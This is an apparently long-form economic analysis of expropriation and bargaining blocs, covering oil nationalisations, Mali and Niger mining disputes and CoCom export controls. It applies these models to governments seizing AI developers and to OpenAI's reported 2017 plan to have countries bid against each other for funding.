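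One explanation is that Iran's leaders overestimated k, because they believed the West could not do without their oil. Another is that they cared less about the money than about getting rid of the company, which many Iranians thought had interfered in their politics for decades. The coup makes the long-run value of k impossible to know, because it came before Iran had time to find more buyers.

### Paying the state later

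Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, worked out the best self-enforcing contract when the firm can choose how much to invest each year. In their model, the firm invests, the project produces a random amount, and the state then either takes its agreed payment or keeps everything. If it keeps everything, the firm never invests again. The state cannot run the project alone, so k is zero.

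The best contract starts with a small investment and pays the state late. The firm does not lose by postponing a payment if both sides discount the future equally, and the state has more to lose by breaking the contract as the payment date approaches. The firm can then safely invest more. Over time, the contract's value to the state never falls, while the firm's expected future profits decline.

In one of their examples, the investment has an even chance each year of producing nothing. Otherwise output is four times the square root of the investment, so the most profitable investment is 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, their formulas imply that the firm begins by investing about 0.29 and raises its investment by roughly half after each good year. The state gets nothing until the fourth good year. The firm then invests the full 1, and the state gets about 0.7 out of an output of 4 in every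 good year. If the discount factor is below two-thirds, the firm can never safely invest the full amount.

The model produces an obsolescing bargain without any of Vernon's causes. Capital in the basic model lasts only one year, and the state learns nothing. The state's share grows only because promising it more later is the cheapest way to stop it from seizing now. The model also gives one reason why governments exempt new foreign firms from tax for several years.

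The agreement depends on the state and the firm always having another year of dealings ahead. Thomas and Worrall point out that a state would certainly expropriate in its last period of dealing with the firm, and a firm that knew this would not invest. The state must also believe the firm's threat to stop investing, even though the firm might want to come back, as Anglo-Iranian did, if the state later offered good terms.

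Firms have found other ways to make seizure less attractive:

- They put different parts of an operation in different countries.
- They use technology that is hard to run without outside help, or keep bringing in new technology.
- They hold back part of the investment. When Imperial Oil resumed a Canadian tar sands project that it had cancelled in 1981, it planned to build it in six separate stages.

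Threats from the firm's own government have a mixed record. In 1962, after Brazil nationalised a telephone company, the US Congress required the president to suspend aid to countries that seized American property and did not honour their obligations within six months. Washington invoked the law only once, in 1963, against Sri Lanka, which had taken over the petrol distribution facilities of several oil companies. Once Sri Lanka had lost the aid, the threat no longer deterred it, and it nationalised almost all the rest.

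### How often states seize, and when

The best-known count is by the political scientist Stephen Kobrin. Thomas and Worrall report that he found at least 1,535 firms in 76 developing countries whose owners were forced to give up some or all of their ownership between 1960 and 1976. He included forced sales and forced contract changes as well as outright seizures. These firms made up 4.4 per cent, by book value, of the foreign-owned businesses in those countries. Most of the governments picked particular firms or industries, and only a small minority seized foreign property in general for ideological reasons.

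Kobrin also counted acts, treating all the seizures in one industry, country and year as a single act. Developing countries committed 598 acts between 1960 and 1985. More than 300 governments held power in those countries during the period, but just 28 of them committed 374 of the acts. The average risk is therefore a poor guide to the risk any one firm faced, which depended heavily on the government it was dealing with.

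Seizures became rare in the 1980s. Minor (1994) extended the count to 1992, found that the decline had continued, and thought seizures unlikely to return soon. He observed that many developing countries had begun to protect foreign investors and were selling off state companies. Seizures increased again from the mid-1990s but did not reach the level of the 1970s. Mining and oil were the most exposed industries, and seizures rose and fell with mineral prices.

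Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin examined oil more closely in research they published in full in 2011. Their earlier summary on the economics site VoxEU describes 73 nationalisations of foreign oil producers between 1960 and 2002. Governments were more likely to nationalise when the oil price was above its long-term trend and when they faced few checks on their power, such as a strong legislature. The same country was more likely to seize when its institutions were weaker, so the second result does not merely reflect differences between stable and unstable countries.

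The price result matches the good-year calculation, but the three economists ask why a government would seize a company that runs the fields better than the state would. A contract could instead provide in advance for higher taxes when prices are high. The economists answer that the government is both a party to such a contract and the authority that would have to enforce it. When prices are high enough, the immediate gain from seizure outweighs anything the company can offer later, even though both sides know that output will suffer.

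The risk of expropriation also affects contracts that are never broken. Another VoxEU article compares countries by how tightly their institutions constrain the executive. Where those constraints are one standard deviation tighter, the government's revenue from oil companies' contracts changes by five cents less for each dollar change in the oil price. Countries that can commit not to seize leave more of the price risk with the company. Elsewhere, the contract has to give the government more in good years, when it would otherwise be most tempted to seize.

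All these counts omit cases in which a firm gave way before the government acted, so they understate the value of the power to seize. For example, Shell sold a controlling stake in the Sakhalin-2 oilfield to Gazprom, the Russian gas monopoly, in December 2006, after an environmental agency had threatened to withdraw the field's licence.

### Mali and Niger, 2023–2026

Two recent mining disputes show what threatening a seizure and carrying one out can achieve. Mali's military government got better terms from a mine's owner by threatening to take the mine, while Niger's military government took a mine and tried to run it.

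Barrick, a Canadian company, owns 80 per cent of Loulo-Gounkoto, Mali's largest gold producer, and the state owns the rest. The mines brought in nearly $900 million in 2024, according to Semafor's *Mining giant Barrick and Mali settle gold dispute* (2025). Barrick resisted applying a new mining code that raised taxes and the state's share in mining projects. The authorities jailed four of its local executives for a year and issued an arrest warrant for its chief executive, according to MiningMX's *Barrick executive visits Mali in sign of improved relations* (2026). Production stopped in January 2025. In June a judge put the mines under a provisional administrator for six months, according to The Canadian Press' *Barrick Mining reaches deal to settle dispute with government in Mali* (2025).

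The two sides settled that November. Barrick agreed to pay 244 billion CFA francs ($430 million), including 50 billion it had paid the year before and 50 billion in tax credits, according to Claims Journal's *Barrick to Pay Mali $430 Million to Settle Gold Mine Dispute* (2025). It also dropped its claims at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, the World Bank's arbitration body. In return, Mali dropped the criminal charges and gave back control of the mines. In November 2026 the head of Barrick's international business met Mali's prime minister and repeated that the company would comply with the new code.

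Mali got money and acceptance of its new mining code, but the dispute damaged the business that Mali was taxing. The mines produced about 190,000 ounces in the first half of 2026, compared with 723,000 in all of 2024, according to Ecofin Agency's *Barrick’s Mali Gold Complex Rebounds After Shutdown* (2026). At that rate, Mali is collecting a larger share of roughly half the 2024 output. Whether it gains overall depends on how soon production recovers.

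Niger went further. The French company Orano owned 63.4 per cent of the country's main uranium producer, Somaïr, and the state owned the rest. After a coup in July 2023, the new military government revoked Orano's permits, and in June 2025 it nationalised Somaïr. It cancelled the original 1968 concession in May 2026 and awarded a permit to a new state company in August, according to World Nuclear News' *Niger awards Arlit uranium mining permit to state-owned company* (2026).

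Niger, like Iran, had trouble selling. In September 2025, at Orano's request, arbitrators at the same World Bank body ordered Niger not to sell the uranium or hand it to anyone else. Hessoun reported in *Uranium du Niger* (2026) that Niger had not exported any by the end of May 2026, and that more than 1,800 tonnes, worth about $380 million, were stuck in the country. Niger's mines minister admitted that the lawsuits were blocking sales even to buyers he considered serious. Niger is also landlocked, and its relations with Benin and Togo, which have ports, had deteriorated.

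A boycott of this sort may not last. A state whose usual customers refuse to buy can look for others among their rivals, which raises k, though Iran had few such customers in 1952. Noude wrote in *Uranium du Niger* (2026) that a Romanian company had reportedly shown interest in a third of the uranium stranded at Niamey airport. Amoussou reported in *Uranium* (2026) that Niger's mines minister received representatives of Uranium One, a Russian state-owned company, on 1 October.

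Niger has also continued to attract other investors. In September 2026 the American government's development bank approved up to $414 million in loans for a Canadian company's uranium project there, according to Reuters' *US seals big uranium investment in Niger, two years after troops left* (2026). That month Niger also signed a mining agreement with Atomic Eagle, an Australian company, for the Madaouela deposit, which Niger had expropriated from an earlier holder in 2024. The agreement begins the process of ending arbitration over the project, according to World Nuclear News' *Agreement clears way for resumption of Niger uranium project* (2026). The state holds 40 per cent of the new operating company.

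This fits poorly with the Thomas and Worrall model, in which the state deals with a single firm and loses all foreign investment if it seizes the firm's assets. If other firms are willing to come in, the state loses much less by seizing, and each firm has to give the state a larger share to be safe from seizure.

### What a seized AI developer would be worth

A home state has at least as much power over an AI developer as Iran had over its oil company. The formula then depends on k, the fraction of the developer's value that the state could keep without the cooperation of the developer's owners and staff.

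One argument for a low k is that a developer's most valuable asset may be its next model, which depends on staff who can resign. Some could move abroad, and many could join a competitor. The seized model would also become outdated, because the computation rivals needed to match it would halve about every eight months.

Suppose that a seized model earns 1 in its first year and loses half its value every eight months after that, and that nobody can improve it. It earns about 0.35 in the second year and 0.13 in the third. With a discount factor of 0.9, the seizure is worth about 1.5, while the business would be worth 10 if the developer kept it at the frontier. A state that already received more than about 15 per cent of the value would do better to leave the firm alone. That threshold would be lower if half the staff left at once and first-year earnings fell too.

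Foreign customers might also leave a developer that its government had seized, particularly if they feared that the government would read their requests or cut them off. If some of the developer's computers were abroad, the host country might refuse to let the new owner use them.

However, there are good reasons to expect a higher k. Iran had to sell its oil to benefit from it. A government that wants a model for its own military or intelligence services can run it themselves, so a boycott by buyers would not take away what it wanted most. And if the firm's own government seized it, a foreign government would be unlikely to defend the firm as Britain defended Anglo-Iranian.

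The staff may also have fewer alternatives than they appear to. A state could give the weights and computers to another domestic developer, whose researchers already know how to build such models. It could also restrict what researchers may do for employers abroad. Some would stay for the pay, the computing power or loyalty to their country. In Chile, most of the people who knew how to run the copper mines were Chileans who stayed. If models come to do most of the research that improves them, a state that takes the model and the computers will also have taken much of the capacity to improve the model, and could control how quickly it becomes outdated.

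A state can also leave the managers in place and use licences and orders, as the US government did with Anthropic in 2026, while the company keeps doing the work. Staff have less reason to leave than after a formal takeover, so the state keeps more of the value. It can also estimate k better, because it can increase the pressure gradually and stop if people begin to resign.

These arguments are partly about different kinds of value. For commercial income over many years, k is probably low, because that income depends on new models, loyal customers and good researchers. It's probably much higher for military use of a model that already exists. If a developer sells the state what it wants for defence, the state has little to gain by seizing the company. A developer that pays its taxes but refuses certain military uses is in more danger, because it is withholding the part of the value that the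 state could most easily get without its cooperation.

The discount factor may matter even more. A government that believes the next AI model will decide a war, or give its owner a lasting lead over every rival, is in something like the last period of the bargaining model. The promise of better AI models later usually protects the developer, but it is worth little to a government that expects the contest to be over by then. At a discount factor of 0.2 and a k of 0.3, such a government would need 86 per cent of the value to leave the developer alone.

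## Libya and OPEC, 1970–1973: states and companies that bargained as blocs

Iran could not sell its oil in 1951 because other countries had plenty to spare and a few large companies controlled the market. In 1970 oil was scarce, and Libya faced 21 companies with conflicting interests. Within a few months it got them to accept higher prices and taxes. Other oil states then made similar demands. The companies formed a joint front in January 1971, but it split within weeks, and by the end of 1973 the exporting states were setting the price of oil themselves.

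### Libya and Occidental

By 1969 Libya supplied a quarter of Western Europe's oil, according to *Libyan Ultimatum*, a chapter of Sampson's 1975 history of the big oil companies. Libyan oil was low in sulphur and did not have to pass through the Suez Canal, shut since the 1967 war. The oil became even harder to replace in May 1970, when a break in Syria closed the pipeline that carried Saudi oil to the Mediterranean.

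Half of Libya's oil came from independents, companies outside the seven known as the majors. Libya had let them in because they had few other fields in the Eastern Hemisphere and would look for oil quickly, but having few other fields also made them easy to pressure.

Colonel Muammar Qaddafi took power in September 1969. His government asked for 40 cents more a barrel and dealt with the companies one by one, starting with Exxon, a major, and Occidental, an independent. Exxon, whose main interests were elsewhere, offered five cents. Libya responded by pressing Occidental, whose refineries in Europe depended on Libyan oil. In May and June 1970 it ordered the company to cut production from 680,000 to 500,000 barrels a day. The official reason was conservation, and many oilmen did think Occidental was pumping too fast.

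In July Armand Hammer, the head of Occidental, asked Exxon for replacement oil so that he could hold out against Libya. He wanted it at close to cost, but Exxon would sell it only at its normal price for outsiders. Without the oil, he gave in around the start of September. Libya's posted price, the official price on which it taxed the companies, rose by 30 cents to $2.53 a barrel, according to GEO ExPro, and would rise another two cents a year for five years. Occidental's tax rate rose from 50 to 58 per cent.

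Two weeks later the three independents in the Oasis consortium accepted similar terms. Shell, their partner, refused, and Libya stopped Shell's 150,000 barrels a day. The heads of Shell and BP wanted all the companies to resist. They thought the companies could meet 85 to 90 per cent of Europe's needs without Libya for at least six months. But European governments did not want to risk a shortage, and without their support a boycott would fail, because European customers could buy directly from Libya. Socal and Texaco, two majors with a joint Libyan concession, soon settled, and the rest followed.

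The American embassy gave its own explanation in *Telegram From the Embassy in Libya to the Department of State* (1970): tankers were almost fully in use, Libya had saved enough money to survive a stoppage, and the companies were too different to act together. The embassy expected other producers to copy Libya, partly because many of their officials were too young to have seen Iran fail.

### Why Libya dealt with the companies one by one

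Suppose ten companies each pay a state 10 a month, and the state wants 13 from each. If it shuts down all ten, it loses 100 a month to gain 30 a month later, so recovering each month's loss takes more than three months of higher payments. If it shuts down only one, and the others accept whatever that company signs, it loses 10 a month for the same gain and recovers each month's loss in about ten days. The best company to start with is the one with the worst alternative to a deal, because it will give in soonest.

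The cut at Occidental was 180,000 barrels a day, about a quarter of what Exxon alone produced in Libya. This loss of output was a crisis for Occidental but a modest loss for the government.

The other companies could have held out, but each settlement made Libya's income more secure, and any that still refused risked losing customers to those that had signed. Some of the majors also had mixed motives. Sampson reports that other companies suspected Socal and Texaco of not minding a price increase that would hurt the independents.

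### The companies' joint front

By the end of 1970 Iran, Iraq, Algeria and Kuwait were demanding a tax rate of 55 per cent, and OPEC had made that its minimum. Libya wanted another 50 cents a barrel. On 11 January 1971 representatives of 23 companies met in New York at the office of John McCloy, a lawyer who worked for all seven majors and most of the large independents. They wrote to OPEC that they would settle only with all producing governments at once.

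The companies also secretly agreed that none of them would settle with Libya without the others' consent, and that if Libya cut one company's production, the others would share the loss in fixed proportions. Companies with oil in the Persian Gulf would supply some of it to independents that had lost production, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the agreement. Hammer had asked Exxon for much the same thing six months earlier.

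The demand for a single settlement lasted only a few days. President Nixon sent John Irwin, an under-secretary of state, to Iran, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. The shah of Iran told Irwin that a single negotiation would commit every producer to Libya's wildest demands. The American ambassador then advised Washington to support separate talks, which undermined the companies' position just as they began bargaining in Tehran. The companies were also badly prepared. Irwin explained in *Telegram From the Under Secretary of State (Irwin)* that Washington had given them assurances about antitrust law only on 15 January, which left no time to work out a joint position.

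The companies did not trust one another either. The independents told an American official that they had joined "to save their skins". They feared that the majors, which depended more on the Gulf, would sacrifice them in Libya, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the London talks that January. The companies sent one team to Tehran and another to Tripoli, hoping that a moderate settlement in the Gulf would restrain Libya. In early February OPEC threatened a total embargo on any company that rejected the 55 per cent rate. The Saudi oil minister had already warned Exxon's negotiator that the companies could not survive a shutdown. The companies signed an agreement in Tehran on 14 February.

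### From Tehran to October 1973

| Agreement or decision | Posted price per barrel | Tax rate |
|---|---|---|
| Libya and Occidental, 1970 | Up 30 cents, to $2.53 | 58% |
| Tehran, February 1971 | Up 30 cents, reaching 50 cents by 1975 | 55% |
| Tripoli, April 1971 | From $2.55 to $3.45 | 60% |
| Six Gulf states, December 1973 | From $5.12 to $11.65 | Not part of the decision |

Most of these figures come from Sampson and the Energy Information Administration's *World Oil Market and Oil Price Chronologies* (2004). The two sources differ on the 1970 tax rate. The chronology gives it as 55 per cent, but also puts Libyan rates just before the Tripoli agreement at 50 to 58 per cent. *Agreement on oil*, a newspaper report of the time from Papers Past, gives the first Tehran increase as 35 cents.

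At Tehran the Gulf states promised not to reopen the deal if producers elsewhere did better. But the agreement did not limit Mediterranean prices. Libya had refused to negotiate until the Gulf states had their terms, and it then used those terms as a starting point. The shah was furious when he saw what Libya had obtained. In July the companies in Iran granted him three more demands, including port dues, according to a note to MacArthur's *Telegram From the Embassy in Iran to the Department of State*. The producers had split the companies' negotiation in two, and each group could ask for whatever the other had won.

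Rivalry among the producers helped them, because a government that accepted less than its neighbour looked weak. *Paper Prepared in the Department of State* warned that others would probably have to match any Libyan nationalisation. The producers also tried to prevent the kind of boycott that had defeated Iran. When Iraq nationalised its main foreign oil company in June 1972, OPEC moved to stop that company's owners from raising production elsewhere.

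The safety net outlasted the demand for a single settlement. The companies first used it when Libya nationalised BP's concession in December 1971. In 1973 oil executives called it "a form of insurance" and said it had helped Bunker Hunt, an American independent, resist Libya's demands. But replacement oil could not stop Libya from taking a concession. It nationalised Bunker Hunt's in June 1973, and by September it had taken 51 per cent of most of the others, including Occidental's.

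Until October 1973 the producers negotiated posted prices with the companies. War broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours on 6 October, and talks on revising the Tehran agreement failed a few days later. On 16 October Iran and five Arab states on the Gulf raised the price without the companies' agreement, and in December they more than doubled it. Separately, Arab producers cut exports and imposed an embargo on the United States over the war.

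The countries that bought the oil did not act together. GAO's *Issues Related To Foreign Sources Of Oil For The United States* (1974), a report by Congress's auditors, found that several of them, including American allies, had made their own supply deals with producers. Oil-buying countries did not set up the International Energy Agency until November 1974.

Fast-growing demand did much to keep OPEC united. A producer could charge more without selling less, so it had little reason to undercut the others. By the early 1980s, production outside OPEC had grown and demand for its oil had fallen. Libya began to offer discounts, and OPEC cut its price by $5 a barrel.

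### CoCom and the Toshiba–Kongsberg sales

The United States and its allies formed a bloc to withhold technology. From 1950 the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) kept lists of goods that its members should not sell to the Soviet Union and other communist countries. It had 16 members by 1987. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes CoCom as a gentlemen's agreement without a treaty. Exceptions required unanimous consent, but CoCom could not punish a member that ignored the rules. Each government licensed and policed its own exporters.

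The United States traded little with the communist countries, so it gave up less than its allies did. It also put pressure on its allies from outside CoCom. A 1951 American law denied aid to any country that let strategic goods through.

Members that followed the rules could lose business to those that did not. In 1976 the American company Cyril Bath applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. French companies had already sold similar machines there without asking CoCom, but France would not admit this, so CoCom refused the American sale. Members could also lose business to lawful competitors. According to Multinational Monitor (1987), the American machinery maker Caterpillar's share of the Soviet market fell from 85 per cent in 1978 to about 15 per cent in 1984 because the Japanese company Komatsu won orders while Caterpillar waited for American licences.

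The best-known breach of CoCom's export controls began in 1980. Spies in the US Navy had told Moscow that the Americans were tracking Soviet submarines by the noise of their propellers, and a Soviet trade organisation sought machines that could make quieter propellers. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group, sold it four for $17.4 million. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers to control them. The machines could move along nine axes at once, and CoCom banned the export of machines with more than two. The companies told their governments that the machines had two axes and were for civilian use in Leningrad. Each machine was two storeys high and weighed more than 220 tonnes, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

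Western governments apparently did not notice until 1985. In one account, a manager at the trading firm that had arranged the sale wrote to CoCom after failing to get paid for his silence. Pentagon officials said they had worked it out from several clues. A Detroit newspaper made the story public in April 1987. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion, and are uncertain partly because the Soviet Union was also improving its submarines in other ways.

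Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. In 1988 a court convicted the company and two of its executives, according to WorldECR's *CISTEC* (2012).

Japan had relied heavily on exporters' honesty. In 1969 a Tokyo court ruled that the trade ministry had no legal power to block exports for strategic reasons, although most companies kept obeying the ministry. After the scandal Japan gave the ministry that power, increased its licensing staff from 40 to 103 and raised the penalties, according to a report by the Nomos Corporation, a firm in Washington. Nearly 2,200 companies set up programmes to check their own exports.

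Larger fines alone might not have achieved much. Before 1987 Japan could already fine an exporter three times the value of a shipment. That fine would have been enough to deter an illegal sale with a hypothetical profit of 30 per cent if the exporter had more than a 10 per cent chance of paying it. So weak inspection was probably the bigger problem.

Congress wanted to punish the companies directly, and the Senate backed a ban of two to five years on imports from both. American manufacturers that used Toshiba parts lobbied against it. The Reagan administration also objected, saying that allied governments were responsible for fixing their own controls (Reagan Library, 1987). A version of the sanctions became law in 1988. CoCom had no penalties of its own, but companies in its member countries could still lose access to the American market.

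### When a bloc holds

A member will stay in a bloc if it would gain less by breaking away than it would later lose. Suppose the bloc is worth b a year to a member, and secretly breaking its rules would earn the member another g a year. Each year there is a chance q that the others find out, in which case the bloc ends and the member loses both from the next year on. With a discount factor d, as in the calculation for Iran, staying loyal is worth b ÷ (1 − d) and cheating is worth (b + g) ÷ (1 − d + dq). The member therefore stays loyal if

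g ≤ b × d × q ÷ (1 − d)

The table shows the largest gain from cheating that a member would resist if the bloc is worth 10 a year to it. The numbers are invented.

| Chance of detection each year | Patient member (d = 0.9) | Desperate member (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 10 |
| 50% | 45 | 5 |
| 10% | 9 | 1 |

Occidental's settlement was public, so it belongs in the top row. The company gave in because it was desperate and had much to gain. The sales to the Soviet Union belong near the bottom. Toshiba Machine also got little direct benefit from CoCom, since the military advantage went to governments. The companies therefore had little reason to obey CoCom except the penalties their governments might impose.

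A bloc can pay a member to stay, as in the auction model of Ukraine's weapons, but it should do so before the member becomes desperate. Suppose one member could gain 60 a year by cheating, with a 50 per cent chance of detection. While it is patient, the others can keep it loyal by paying it about 3.4 a year. The bloc is then worth 13.4 to it, and the largest gain from cheating that it would forgo rises to just over 60. Once it is desperate, they would have to pay it 110. Replacement oil would have cost the companies less, because it reduces the gain from breaking away. Exxon refused to supply it on Hammer's terms in July 1970, and by the time the companies agreed on their safety net, Libya had already won the first round of bargaining.

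A bloc is easier to hold together when its members have similar needs, because terms that keep one member loyal will usually keep the others loyal too. The major oil companies and the independents needed different terms from each other, as did the United States and its trading allies in CoCom.

### A bloc of states against an AI developer

States that demand joint terms from an AI developer, including those now trying to obtain AI together, are in much the same position as the oil companies in 1971. The developer can refuse one country and lose only that country's payments. It would do best to start with the state that a delay would hurt most, such as one that expects a war. It can restore network access as soon as that state accepts its terms.

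The other states could offer a safety net by lending computers to the excluded state and running an open-weight model for it. That might be enough to run tax offices or hospitals, but not to meet the needs of a country whose enemy has the latest model. Such a country already has the strongest reason to leave the bloc. Members could instead share their own access to the developer's model, but the developer could forbid this and watch for unusual use.

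Military rivalry makes a bloc harder to hold together. An oil company that settled with Libya might have taken some of its competitors' customers, but a state that breaks ranks to buy a powerful model might gain a military lead over the other members, so g includes the value of that lead. A bloc that contains two enemies is therefore unlikely to last. A bloc of countries that fear the same outsider is more likely to last, provided none of them thinks it can get protection on better terms alone.

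Cheating would also be hard to detect. CoCom's members took years to find out about machines weighing more than 220 tonnes, and a defence ministry's access to a model over a network leaves its partners much less to see. Joint terms for public uses, such as health services, would be easier to enforce than terms that also cover intelligence and military work.

States that want to deny AI to a common adversary, as CoCom did with machine tools, need the support of the developer's home state, because only the home state can license and punish the developer. If they want better terms from an American developer, the United States may oppose them. It could then use the aid and trade that helped keep allies in CoCom to draw states out of the bloc. To hold the bloc together, another large member would have to penalize states that left or compensate those that stayed for turning down Washington's offers.

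Even a united bloc may fail if the developer does not need its business. If the bloc refuses to buy, a developer with more customers than computing power can sell to others. But if the developer has idle computers and debts to pay, or if a competitor offers a similar model, the bloc can wait, as the oil companies could in 1951.

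## OpenAI's 2017 plan to have countries bid against each other

In 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory with no product and too little money for the research it wanted to do. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* in April 2026 that its leaders had considered raising money from governments by setting the United States, China and Russia against one another. OpenAI would have used much the same method on states that Libya used on oil companies in 1970, when it won higher prices by dealing with them one at a time.

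### What the plan was

The idea came out of a discussion about how to avoid an arms race. Page Hedley, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, had suggested to executives that AI laboratories might form a coalition and eventually work with an international body like NATO. By Hedley's account, Greg Brockman, a co-founder and now president of OpenAI, kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*, which summarises the article, reports that Brockman then made a counterproposal that OpenAI could enrich itself by playing world powers against one another, perhaps in a bidding war.

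Hedley thought the reasoning was that having countries bid against each other had worked for nuclear weapons. It is unclear which case that could be. In Ukraine, the nearest precedent, two powers paid to have warheads removed, but neither bid for them. In *OpenAI #16*, a commentary on the article, the blogger thezvi quotes Hedley summarizing the premise as "what if we sold it to Putin?"

Several people told the reporters that executives only grew more excited about what staff came to call the "countries plan", and documents from the time supported their account. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and now at its competitor Anthropic, said Brockman wanted "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". In Clark's view, this "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". Executives discussed the approach with at least one potential donor. Later that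 month, several employees talked about quitting, and the executives dropped the plan.

OpenAI needed money. Brockman testified in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that Musk wanted to change OpenAI's corporate structure in 2017 because raising enough money as a nonprofit would be too hard (The Star, *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonize Mars, OpenAI president testifies at trial*, 2026).

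Altman also asked Washington for money. In the summer of 2017, according to the *New Yorker* article, he told American intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. When they pressed him for evidence, he answered, "I've heard things." Altman says he does not recall describing China's efforts in exactly that way. Like the countries plan, this pitch relied on a government's fear that a rival would get the technology first.

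### What OpenAI disputes

A version of the story had already come out in 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired that year, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI's leaders had once laid out a plan to fund and sell AGI through a bidding war between the American, Chinese and Russian governments. Aschenbrenner said he had heard this from several people, that it did not come from his time at OpenAI, and that he had not seen the memo. His account shows that the story was circulating by then, but it is weak as independent evidence because his informants may have been the same people who later spoke to *The New Yorker*.

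In 2024, OpenAI told Business Insider that it disagreed with Aschenbrenner's characterisation of its work, Al-Sibai reported in *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War*. Its 2026 reply was more specific. It called the article's description of the plan "ridiculous" and said that at most "ideas were batted around at a high level" about how to encourage cooperation between nations. Brockman says he was not serious, according to thezvi. In *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a WNYC Studios radio interview with the two reporters, Marantz recalled another defence, that OpenAI had talked about giving the technology to these countries, not selling it.

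None of these replies denies that the discussions took place. The conversation with a donor and the talk of resignations also suggest that people inside OpenAI believed their leaders were serious about the plan. But Clark works for a competitor, and the public has not seen the documents. Nobody in these accounts describes a price, a draft contract or an offer to a foreign government. OpenAI's leaders probably considered the plan seriously, but briefly and without working out the details.

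The accounts also differ on what the plan was. Farrow described it on the radio as selling AGI to the highest international bidder. That would be an auction with one winner, as in the model of Ukraine's weapons, and it would leave the losing countries frightened. In Clark's description every country pays, and all of them could end up with the same technology and less money.

### Was it a prisoner's dilemma?

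In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but if they all act selfishly, they all end up worse off than if none had. If Clark's phrase is accurate, each country would have paid OpenAI even if it expected the others to refuse.

Suppose three states can each buy access for 4. A state without access loses 5 for each state that has it. A state with access gains either 3 or 1.5 for each state without it, and the table compares these two cases. These numbers are invented.

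| Other states that pay | Result of paying, if the advantage is 3 | Result of paying, if the advantage is 1.5 | Result of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| One | −1 | −2.5 | −5 |
| Two | −4 | −4 | −10 |

With an advantage of 3, the game is a true prisoner's dilemma. Paying beats refusing in every row, so all three states pay and end up with −4, although they would have had 0 if they had all refused.

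With an advantage of 1.5, a state should pay if it expects the others to pay and refuse if it expects them to refuse, because paying alone would leave it with −1. Everyone paying and everyone refusing are both stable, so the result depends on what each state expects. If the three governments could talk, they would have a good chance of agreeing to refuse, since none would gain by breaking the agreement.

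Fear alone therefore does not create a prisoner's dilemma. Even if the loss from a rival's access were 50 instead of 5, a state would have nothing to fear as long as the others refused to pay. The prospect of getting ahead is what tempts a state to pay first. In the example, paying first is worthwhile only if the advantage over two rivals exceeds the price.

A prisoner's dilemma was even less likely in 2017 because OpenAI was asking for money to build something that did not exist. If it needed payments from two states before it could build anything, a state that paid alone would lose its 4 and get nothing, even with an advantage of 3. If one other state was paying, refusing would stop the project and leave the refuser with 0, while paying would leave it with −1. Paying would make sense only if both other states paid. Governments could have avoided the danger by doing nothing, unless they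 believed that a rival was building the technology anyway, as Altman was telling American officials.

### Different prices for different states

A seller that charges all three states 4 when the advantage is 1.5 risks selling to nobody. It can remove that risk through divide and conquer, which means offering each buyer separate terms so that every buyer accepts although all would be better off refusing. It makes three public offers:

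1. State A can have access for just under 3. If B and C refuse, A gains 1.5 over each of them, so it should accept. If they buy, A has even more reason to accept.
2. State B knows that A will accept. Refusing would cost B at least 5, and buying would give it an advantage of 1.5 over C if C refused. B will therefore pay just under 6.5.
3. State C knows that both rivals will have access. Refusing would cost it 10, so it will pay just under 10.

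The seller collects about 19.5. Once all three states have access, none has an advantage over another, so they have paid to end up where they started. Each offer was worth accepting when it came, so no state has made a mistake.

| Offer (advantage of 1.5) | Revenue if all accept | Can all three refuse instead? |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 3 to everyone | 9 | No |
| Just under 3, 6.5 and 10 | 19.5 | No |
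| Just under 10 to everyone | 30 | Yes |

In *Contracting with Externalities* (1999), the economist Ilya Segal developed a general theory of such sales, in which one seller's contract with each buyer affects the other buyers. If the seller commits to public offers, the harm to buyers who do not sign distorts the outcome. In the example, C pays nearly 10 just to escape that harm, since access gives it no lead over anyone. If the seller can also make each buyer's terms depend on what the others do, it can make threats like those that earned 26 in the Ukraine example.

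Segal and Michael Whinston applied the idea in 2000 to a company that wants to keep a competitor out of its market. The competitor needs a minimum number of customers to survive. The company pays some customers well to sign exclusive contracts, until too few are left to sustain the competitor. The remaining customers then have no other supplier, so the company doesn't need to pay them anything. If the customers could discuss the offers, they would all want to refuse, but the generous early offers make it hard for them to keep to that.

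These methods matter most when buyers become more eager as others buy. *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) examines what happens if the seller must offer everyone the same terms, or cannot steer buyers towards the outcome it prefers. The effects depend on whether buyers become more or less eager to trade as others trade more. In the example, the most a state will pay rises from 3 to 6.5 to 10 as its rivals buy. If the advantage over each excluded state were 6, the most it would pay would fall from 12 to 11 to 10. The seller could then charge every state just under 10 and collect almost 30 without any special offers. The seller can therefore exploit states most easily when they care more about getting ahead than about falling behind.

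In *Contracts and Externalities*, Genicot and Ray (2003) studied how such a sale unfolds when each buyer's alternative to signing gets worse as others sign. The seller first makes good offers to several buyers at once, then approaches the rest one by one with terms close to the worst alternative any buyer could face. If the seller can approach the same buyer repeatedly, buyers can sometimes hold out for a long time. But they eventually give in, and even very patient buyers end up worse off than if everyone had stayed out.

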